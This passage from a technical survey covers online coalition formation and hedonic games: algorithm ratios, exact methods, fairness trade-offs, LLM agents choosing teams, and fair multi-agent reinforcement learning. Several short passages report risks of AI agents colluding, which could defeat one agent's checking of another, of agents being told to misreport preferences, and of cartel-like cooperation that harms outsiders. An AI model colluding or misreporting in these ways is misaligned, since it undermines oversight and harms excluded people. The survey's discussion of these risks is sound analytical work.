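If the number of agents, n, is even and known in advance, a simple rule achieves on average at least 1/(n − 1) of all the positive value in the game, so its ratio is at most n − 1. The rule leaves the first half of the agents unpaired as they arrive. It then considers pairing the first agent of the second half with the first agent of the first half, the second with the second, and so on, and forms each pair that has a positive value. The guarantee holds because every possible pair has the same probability, 1/(n − 1), of being considered. The best matching has the same guarantee when all agents are known in advance.

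If n is unknown, the algorithm can treat the arrivals as successive batches of 2, 4, 8 and so on, which weakens the guarantee by at most another factor of 32.

Waiting is important because a greedy algorithm commits too early. Suppose X and Y are worth 1 to each other, 49 agents are worth a tiny amount to X, another 49 are worth a tiny amount to Y, and all other pairs are incompatible. The greedy algorithm pairs X with Y in only one of 1,275 arrival orders on average, because X or Y is usually already matched with a nearly worthless partner. If the algorithm leaves the first 50 agents unmatched as they arrive and places the rest greedily, it pairs X with Y in one of 50 orders. Bullinger and Romen prove that the greedy algorithm's ratio grows with n² and that no algorithm has a ratio below 3. It remains open whether any algorithm can do much better than a ratio proportional to n.

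None of these results guarantees anything to the worst-off agent. In the line with values of 1 and −1, the greedy algorithm gives everyone a friend in three quarters of all arrival orders if it breaks ties at random. With 25 such lines, where agents in different lines dislike each other, it achieves 87.5 per cent of the highest total on average, but the probability that all 100 agents have a friend is only about 1 in 1,300. Each individual agent still has at least a 75 per cent chance of having a friend. As with lotteries over partitions, the result therefore looks much better when measured by the lowest average utility of any agent than by the average utility of whoever is worst off in each outcome.

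### Breaking up coalitions

In Bullinger and Romen's other model, the adversary controls the arrival order, but the algorithm can dissolve a coalition into single agents when a new agent arrives. The newcomer may then pair with one of them. Agents already present cannot rejoin each other, so a single agent can get a partner only if a later arrival joins it.

The algorithm can now separate X from Y and pair X with Z, which raises the total utility to 20 but lowers Y's utility from 1 to 0.

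Dissolving a pair whenever this raises the total can be a mistake. Suppose 100 agents stand in a line and arrive in that order. Each pair of neighbors is worth slightly more than the one before, and all other pairs are incompatible. A greedy algorithm keeps breaking up the latest pair to form the next one, and ends with one pair instead of 50. Bullinger and Romen's algorithm therefore dissolves a pair only if the new one is worth at least 1 + √2/2, or about 1.71, times as much. This guarantees at least 17 per cent of the value of the best matching, which gives a ratio of at most (3 + 2√2)n, or about 5.8n, for total welfare. They also prove that no deterministic algorithm has a ratio below n/12.

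No deterministic algorithm has a finite ratio for minimum welfare, even if it can dissolve coalitions and all values are 1 or −1. Suppose B and C are paired when A arrives, and A is a friend of B and an enemy of C. If the algorithm keeps B and C together, the next arrival is D, whose only friend is C. The algorithm can dissolve the pair and match C with D, but A and B can no longer join each other. If it instead pairs A with B and leaves C alone, D arrives with A as its only friend. The algorithm can dissolve the new pair and match A with D, but B and C can no longer reunite. In both cases, two pairs would have given everyone a friend. The algorithm's other options do no better.

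### Constant ratios in fractional games

A maximum-weight matching has a ratio of 2 in fractional games, so an online matching algorithm with a ratio of r has a ratio of at most 2r for total welfare. In the basic model, the best ratio for deterministic algorithms is 4W, which still depends on the range of values.

Bullinger, Romen and Schlenga (2025) show in *The Power of Matching for Online Fractional Hedonic Games* that this dependence disappears if the algorithm can dissolve coalitions. The rule with the 1.71 threshold then has a ratio of 6 + 4√2, or about 11.7, which the paper writes as 1/(6 + 4√2). No deterministic algorithm can do better in this setting. For random arrival without dissolution, they give an algorithm with a ratio of about 6 for large n and prove that no ratio below 3 is possible.

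A newer version of the paper by Bullinger, Romen and Schlenga (2026) closes this gap with an algorithm whose ratio approaches 3 as n grows. The first three agents stay alone. For each later arrival, the algorithm computes the best fractional matching of everyone present, where an agent may be matched half with one partner and half with another. It uses these shares as probabilities to draw a partner for the newcomer and forms the pair if that partner is still free. It also randomly withdraws some single agents from further matching so that everyone present is equally likely to be free.

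To see why no algorithm can beat 3, suppose X has many possible partners whose values differ so much that only the best one matters. To pair X with the best partner a third of the time, an algorithm must have paired X with someone about two thirds of the time by the point when many agents have arrived. In another game, Y also has many possible partners, but X and Y are worth far more to each other than anyone else is to either. The algorithm cannot distinguish the two games until both X and Y have arrived, and by then the first of them is still free only about a third of the time.

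The table compares the best ratios in games with negative values.

| What changes | Total, additive | Total, fractional | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none finite | none finite | none finite |
| Values between 1 and W in size | about Wn | 4W | none finite |
| Random arrival order | between 3 and order n | 3 for large n | no known guarantee |
| Coalitions can be dissolved | order n | 6 + 4√2 | none finite |

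The entries refer to deterministic algorithms, except those for random arrival. The last column also applies to fractional games, because dividing by coalition size does not change whether an agent's utility is positive.

### Letting agents wait

A designer may also be able to delay placing an agent. Cohen (2026), in *Delayed Assignments in Online Non-Centroid Clustering with Stochastic Arrivals*, considers a gaming platform that must form teams of fixed sizes. The platform wants teammates to have similar skills and playing styles, but players dislike waiting. Each pair of teammates adds the difference between the two players, plus both their waiting times, to the team's penalty.

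The algorithm lets two waiting players start a team once their combined waiting time reaches the difference between them, so players who differ more must wait longer to be matched. If players' characteristics are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, even an unknown one, the expected total cost stays within a constant factor of the lowest possible as the number of players grows. If an adversary chooses the arrivals, no algorithm can guarantee a constant factor.

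Cohen extends the result to hedonic games, but the guarantee covers only the total cost. A player with an unusual style may wait a long time and still get poorly matched teammates, which barely affects the total when there are enough other players.

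## What do these results imply for designing systems of cooperating AI agents?

A designer who has to divide ten AI agents into teams can ignore the hardness results, because a computer can check all 115,975 partitions. For twenty agents, checking every partition at a million per second would take more than a year and a half, but other exact methods can find the best partition much faster.

### Exact methods for moderate numbers of agents

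*Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) describes dynamic programming over subsets and integer programming as two exact ways to find the partition with the highest total.

Dynamic programming finds the highest total welfare for every subset of the agents, starting with the smallest subsets. For each subset, it picks one member, tries every coalition that member could be in, and adds the coalition's total to the best total already found for the remaining agents. In the four-agent line, suppose it picks A from the full set. If A is alone, B, C and D have a best total of 20. If A is with B, each of the pairs AB and CD has a total of 2, which makes 4. Every other coalition containing A leads to a negative total, so the answer is 20.

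At each step, every agent is in the coalition being tried, in the rest of the subset, or outside the subset, so there are at most 3ⁿ combinations for n agents. That is about 3.5 billion for twenty agents, which is manageable, but about 200 trillion for thirty, where the method also has to store results for a billion subsets. Some algorithms skip part of this work. *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (2024) describes one that processes subsets of up to two thirds of the agents and then goes straight to the full set.

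The same method can maximize the utility of the worst-off agent. Instead of adding two totals, it takes the lower of two numbers: the lowest utility in the coalition and the highest minimum utility the remaining agents can achieve. In the line, this gives 0 if A is alone and 1 if A is with B. The designer can then run the method again to maximize the total, excluding every coalition that gives any agent less than 1. Guaranteeing every agent at least 1 reduces the maximum total from 20 to 4.

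In integer programming, each possible coalition has a variable that is 1 if the coalition forms and 0 otherwise, and each agent must be in exactly one coalition that forms. The solver first allows fractions, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper bound on total welfare. It then fixes variables to 0 or 1 one at a time, and abandons any branch whose upper bound is no better than the best partition found so far. For example, suppose three agents are mutual friends, each gains 1 from being with a friend, and coalitions can have at most two members. With fractions, the variable for each of the three pairs can be 1/2, for a total of 3, while the best actual partition leaves one agent alone and has a total of 2.

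Thirty agents can form more than a billion possible coalitions, but in an additively separable game the designer can describe any partition with 435 variables, one for each pair, that record whether the two agents are together. Constraints ensure that if X is with Y and Y is with Z, then X is with Z. Each agent's utility is the sum of its values for its partners, so the designer can also require a minimum utility for every agent.

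The solver's running time is hard to predict, but if the designer stops it early, it can still return the best partition it has found and an upper bound on the optimal value. Dynamic programming, by contrast, has to process many subsets before it produces anything useful.

### Making the game easier

A designer of AI agents can often change the coalition formation game itself. If two agents conflict because they use different data formats or compete for the same tool, fixing the cause may take less work than searching for a partition that keeps them apart. If no values are negative and coalitions are unrestricted, putting all agents in one coalition is best by every measure. If some values are still negative but all values sum to at least zero, a fast algorithm can guarantee a much larger share of the maximum total welfare than it can without that condition.

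However, making incompatibilities milder without removing them can backfire, as in the line, where B leaves A once the −20s become −4s. Some incompatibilities are also safeguards. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents trained in the same way may be able to collude or may fail together. If one agent checks another's work, the designer may have good reason to keep them in separate teams.

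Designers can also limit team size. With at most three members per team, thirty agents can form only 4,525 coalitions, few enough to list in an integer program. If each agent's utility is its number of friends, a limit of s members also keeps the price of fairness at or below s − 1. With teams of two, a matching algorithm finds the highest total welfare quickly, however many agents there are.

The drawback of limiting team size is that agents lose partners they could have had. If 100 agents all work well together, teams of five give each agent four partners instead of 99. A limit can also create a conflict between maximizing total welfare and helping the worst-off agent where none existed. This happens in the line when nobody dislikes anyone and teams are limited to two.

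A designer can also record only the most important relationships, so that the network is sparse. If the network also has low treewidth, dynamic programming quickly finds the coalitions with the highest total welfare and, if the values are small whole numbers, those with the highest welfare for the worst-off agent. Omitting relationships can lower total welfare by at most the sum of the omitted absolute values, so leaving out 1,000 values of 0.01 each can lower it by at most 10.

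But this loss may fall mainly on a few agents. If an agent has ten relationships worth 0.1 each and the designer omits them all, the algorithm treats that agent as indifferent to everyone, even though it could have had a utility of 1. To protect the worst-off, the designer should keep each agent's most valuable relationships, even if they are weaker than other agents' relationships.

### Repairing a partition and measuring the shortfall

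For larger systems, a designer can start from a partition with a high total and improve it for the worst-off agents. At the three schools, this raised the minimum and lowered the total only slightly. But a search that makes one small change at a time can get stuck. In the line example, if the search starts from {A}, {B,C}, {D} and B joins A, the agents' utilities go from 0, 0, 10, 10 to 0, 0, 1, 1, which is worse by leximin. The same happens if C joins D. The search therefore stops, although making both moves would give everyone 1.

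*A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (2025) describes a search graph whose steps split and merge whole coalitions. These steps do not solve this problem, because splitting B and C leaves everyone with 0, which is also worse than the starting point. The search must be able to break up a coalition and place all its members in one step, or temporarily accept a worse partition.

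A few additions are enough to bound how much such a search may have missed. In an additive game, no agent can get more than the sum of its positive values. In the line, these sums are 1, 11, 11 and 1, so no total can exceed 24, and a partition with a total of 20 has at least 83 per cent of the maximum. The lowest sum is 1, so the partition that gives everyone 1 has the highest possible minimum.

However, a simple bound can be far too high. Suppose 99 agents each have a mutual value of 1 with a hub and are incompatible with each other at −1. The positive values add up to 198, but the highest total is 2, because the hub can usefully have only one partner. If the integer program has a variable for each pair, allowing fractional solutions gives a bound of 99, since the hub can be half together with each of the other agents. With a variable for each coalition, the bound is exactly 2, but listing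 all the coalitions is impossible unless team size is limited. A large gap between a partition's total and the bound may therefore mean that the partition is poor or that the bound is too high.

### Language-model agents that choose their own teams

In Guo, Wu and Yiu's *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (April 2026), language-model agents choose their own teams. The experiments used six agents, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. These 2024 models were already well behind the state of the art when the paper appeared.

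Each of the 2,400 episodes involved one question requiring mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. In each round, the agents compared their current team with the alternatives, and one agent could move. The episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. Under the researchers' protocol, Coalition-of-Thought, an agent considers each team's skills, the gaps they fill, the likely performance and the coordination overhead before stating its preference.

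| Method | Nash stable partitions | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random teams | 28.3% | 0.58 |
| Greedy choice | 52.1% | 0.69 |
| Plain prompting | 41.8% | 0.72 |
| Chain-of-thought (general step-by-step reasoning) | 58.4% | 0.75 |
| Majority vote over several chains of thought | 62.7% | 0.77 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.81 |

The underlying model is a hedonic game. A team's score on each of the three skills is its best member's score, between 0 and 1. The team's value is the average of these scores minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × k^1.3, where k is the number of members. The model assumes that members share this value equally, so one agent can be worse off than another only if they are in different teams.

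Total and minimum welfare can still conflict. In an example from the paper, a strong agent gets 0.85 alone and a weak one gets 0.25. As a team they get about 0.32 each, which is better for the weak agent but lowers the total from 1.10 to 0.63. The ratio of these totals, called the price of fairness, is about 1.7. No partition is Nash stable, because the weak agent always wants to join and the strong one always wants to leave.

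Another example in the paper has three agents with different strengths. Two of them get 0.10 each as a pair, and all three together get 0.02 each. By the same formula, each agent would get at least 0.30 alone, so it is best for everyone to work alone, both for total welfare and for the worst-off agent.

The same is true of the six agents in the experiments. Given their skill scores, the formula assigns each agent a value of at least 0.51 alone, at most 0.20 in a pair, and less in any larger team. With these values, the only Nash stable partition leaves every agent alone. Yet the teams that formed under Coalition-of-Thought had 2.1 members on average.

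The way Guo and colleagues checked stability may explain this. They asked each agent three times whether it would rather be in another team or alone, and counted a partition as stable if the majority of answers never favored a move. The 73.2 per cent therefore measures how often the agents were content to stay, which may differ from how often they had nothing to gain by moving. The agents gave the same answer to a repeated question 86 per cent of the time under Coalition-of-Thought and 64 per cent under plain prompting. The paper concludes that this consistency is the main cause of stability, but an agent that keeps making the same mistake also appears stable.

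In the paper, "welfare" means the accuracy of the answers, which benefits whoever asked the question, rather than the sum of the agents' utilities. The results include no figure for the worst-off agent. Mixed teams were more accurate than agents that all ran on Claude (0.81 compared with 0.74), but the Claude agents formed stable partitions more often, in 81.2 per cent of episodes.

Doubling the coordination cost coefficient from 0.10 to 0.20 reduced the average team from 2.4 members to 1.8. With these smaller teams, the share of stable partitions rose from 70.1 to 74.8 per cent, but accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.76. Adding agents reduced the share of stable partitions from 82.3 per cent with four agents to 57.2 per cent with ten.

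Telling an agent to be fair does not guarantee a fair result. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) studied negotiations between language-model agents aligned with different ethical frameworks. An agent scored 5.17 on the utilitarian measure when aligned with utilitarianism, but 5.54 when aligned with a framework that prioritizes the worse-off. The paper concludes that fairness should be assessed for the negotiation as a whole rather than for any single agent.

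### Training agents for a fair objective

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Researchers often train them to maximize the sum of all rewards. To give more weight to agents with low rewards, they can instead use α-fairness, which moves from total welfare at α = 0 through Nash welfare at α = 1 toward minimum welfare as α grows. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) replaces the usual sum with a version that ranks outcomes the same way but is easier to interpret:

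(Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / n)^(1/(1−α)).

If every agent gets the same utility, the result equals that utility. For two agents with utilities 1 and 10, the result is 5.5 at α = 0, about 3.2 at α = 1 and about 1.8 at α = 2, and it approaches 1 as α grows.

A common test is CleanUp, a simulated world in which agents get rewards only for picking apples, but apples grow only if someone cleans a river. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) trained seven agents in this world. When the objective was total welfare, the agents picked about 40 apples per episode, and only two learned to harvest. The Gini coefficient was near 0.8; it is 0 if everyone gets the same and close to 1 if one of many agents gets everything. When the objective was Nash welfare, the agents picked about 120 apples and shared them fairly evenly.

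The agents trained for fairness achieved a higher total only because the agents trained to maximize the total failed to do so, reaching at most a third of what was possible. The price of fairness can never be below 1, so no fair outcome can exceed the maximum total. According to Xu and colleagues, each agent received credit for everyone's apples whatever it did, so it could not easily learn which of its own actions helped. Their result therefore shows that a fair objective can be easier to learn from, but it is little evidence of how much total welfare agents must give up for a fair outcome.

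That loss is easier to see in Unfair Coins, a game in Kim and Sycara's *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025). A green and a red agent get 1 for each coin they collect, but taking a coin of the other agent's color reduces that agent's reward by 2. On average, 15 of every 16 coins are green. If each agent takes only its own color, they get 15 and 1, for a total of 16. To equalize their rewards, the red agent must also take an average of 3.5 green coins out of every 16 coins. Both then get 4.5, for a total of 9. If the agents collect every coin, the price of fairness is 16/9, or about 1.8.

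Kim and Sycara's method, FCGrad, gives each agent two directions in which to adjust its behavior, one that raises its own reward and one that raises the average reward. If the two conflict, the agent follows the direction for whichever reward is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other. An agent that is worse off than average thus raises its own reward without lowering the average, at least for small steps. The table shows the Gini coefficient after training.

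| Task | Trained on average reward | Trained on own reward | FCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Coins | 0.474 | 0.509 | 0.010 |
| Cleanup | 0.558 | 0.522 | 0.223 |
| Harvest | 0.182 | 0.136 | 0.093 |

In Harvest, where apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them, a method that directly penalizes inequality did slightly better, with a Gini coefficient of 0.087. A low Gini coefficient can also mean that everyone is equally badly off, so the researchers also report the minimum reward. FCGrad had the highest minimum of the methods tested in Unfair Coins and Cleanup. In Cleanup, its average reward was also similar to that of agents trained to maximize the average. The results are averages over only four training runs.

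Setting α very high does not reliably protect the worst-off agent. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in CleanUp and Harvest. Higher values generally led to more equal outcomes, but training deteriorated above 1, and one of the two algorithms had trouble at 1.5. At α = 1.5, their method gives an agent with an expected reward of 1 about 32 times the weight of one with an expected reward of 10. Training then depends mostly on the agents that learn worst, and becomes unstable if those agents stop finding better actions.

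Xu and colleagues also prove that, under idealized conditions, their method approaches a Nash equilibrium in which no agent can raise the shared fair objective by changing its behavior alone. An agent that pursued only its own reward might still gain by deviating, so the result does not imply that self-interested agents would accept the fair outcome. In all these tasks, the agents act in a shared environment and do not have to divide into coalitions.

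### Whose welfare do the utilities measure?

If one company owns all the agents and uses them as tools, it may not matter that one of them has a utility of 0. In the line, the company gets 20 when B and C work together, and A and D can do something else or be switched off. The company receives all the benefits, so protecting the worst-off agent would only reduce them. It should maximize the total, provided the utilities add up to what it wants, such as correct answers.

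Minimum welfare becomes important if the agents represent different people. The designer should then combine the utilities of each user's agents before comparing users, because the worst-off agent may not belong to the worst-off user. Suppose one user has three agents with utilities of 6, 6 and 0, and another user has a single agent with a utility of 2. Moving one unit from the single agent to the agent with 0 raises the minimum across agents from 0 to 1. But it also takes half of the second user's utility and gives it to a user who already had six times as much.

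Differences between agents can also create unfairness between users. Hammond and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for the advantage of people who have more, or more capable, agents. Strong agents tend to be attractive partners, so if agents can choose partners freely, the strong ones may group together and leave users with weaker agents at a disadvantage. Users who feel that a system shares its benefits unfairly may also stop cooperating. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes this risk for groups in general.

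In other systems, no agent represents the people who matter. *MAFE* (Lazri, Nakra and colleagues, 2025) simulates lending, healthcare and higher education. The agents in its healthcare model are an insurer, a hospital and a central planner, but the researchers measure fairness among the patients, for example by comparing death rates in two regions. All three agents could get the same reward while patients in one region die twice as often as those in the other. Lazri and colleagues therefore argue that fairness among agents cannot replace fairness among the groups of people the agents' decisions affect.

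Unfairness can also accumulate across systems. Suppose ten systems each divide the same 100 users into teams and have to leave one user without a partner. If they all use the same rule, the same user may be left out ten times, whereas by coordinating they can leave out a different user each time. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that small amounts of unfairness can add up for the same people, but that systems that decide together may be able to cancel them out.

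*The Optimization Trilemma* (2026) makes the trade-offs between a system's efficiency, its agents' comfort, and fairness visible by treating them as separate goals. A designer can do the same for coalitions by stating whose utilities count, how they are measured, and how much total welfare may be given up for the worst-off. Maximizing total welfare implicitly sets that amount to zero. The disadvantage of stating these rules is that people who know them can instruct their agents to misreport their preferences, unless the designer can observe how well the agents work together.

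### Harm to outsiders

A partition that is good for the agents can be bad for everyone else. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* warns that agents who become better at cooperating may harm those they exclude, as when sellers agree to keep prices high. It also points out that competition can benefit society, so preventing some agents from cooperating may be desirable. Guo and colleagues raise a similar concern about language-model agents and call for transparency in systems that use several of them.

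Total welfare in a hedonic game includes only the welfare of the agents being divided into coalitions. If two sellers gain 10 each by colluding and their customers lose 30, the partition that puts the sellers together has a total welfare of 20, even though sellers and customers combined lose 10. Protecting the worst-off seller would not help the customers either.

If the harm depends only on which agents form the coalition, the designer can subtract it from the coalition's value. The sellers' coalition then has a value of −10, so dynamic programming keeps them apart, and the method takes no longer than before. However, the designer must estimate the harm for every coalition that might cause any. If the harm also depends on how the other agents are grouped, for example because a cartel can raise prices further when its rivals collude too, the designer can no longer value each coalition separately.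 Dynamic programming over subsets then fails, because the best partition of the remaining agents depends on which coalition the others have formed.
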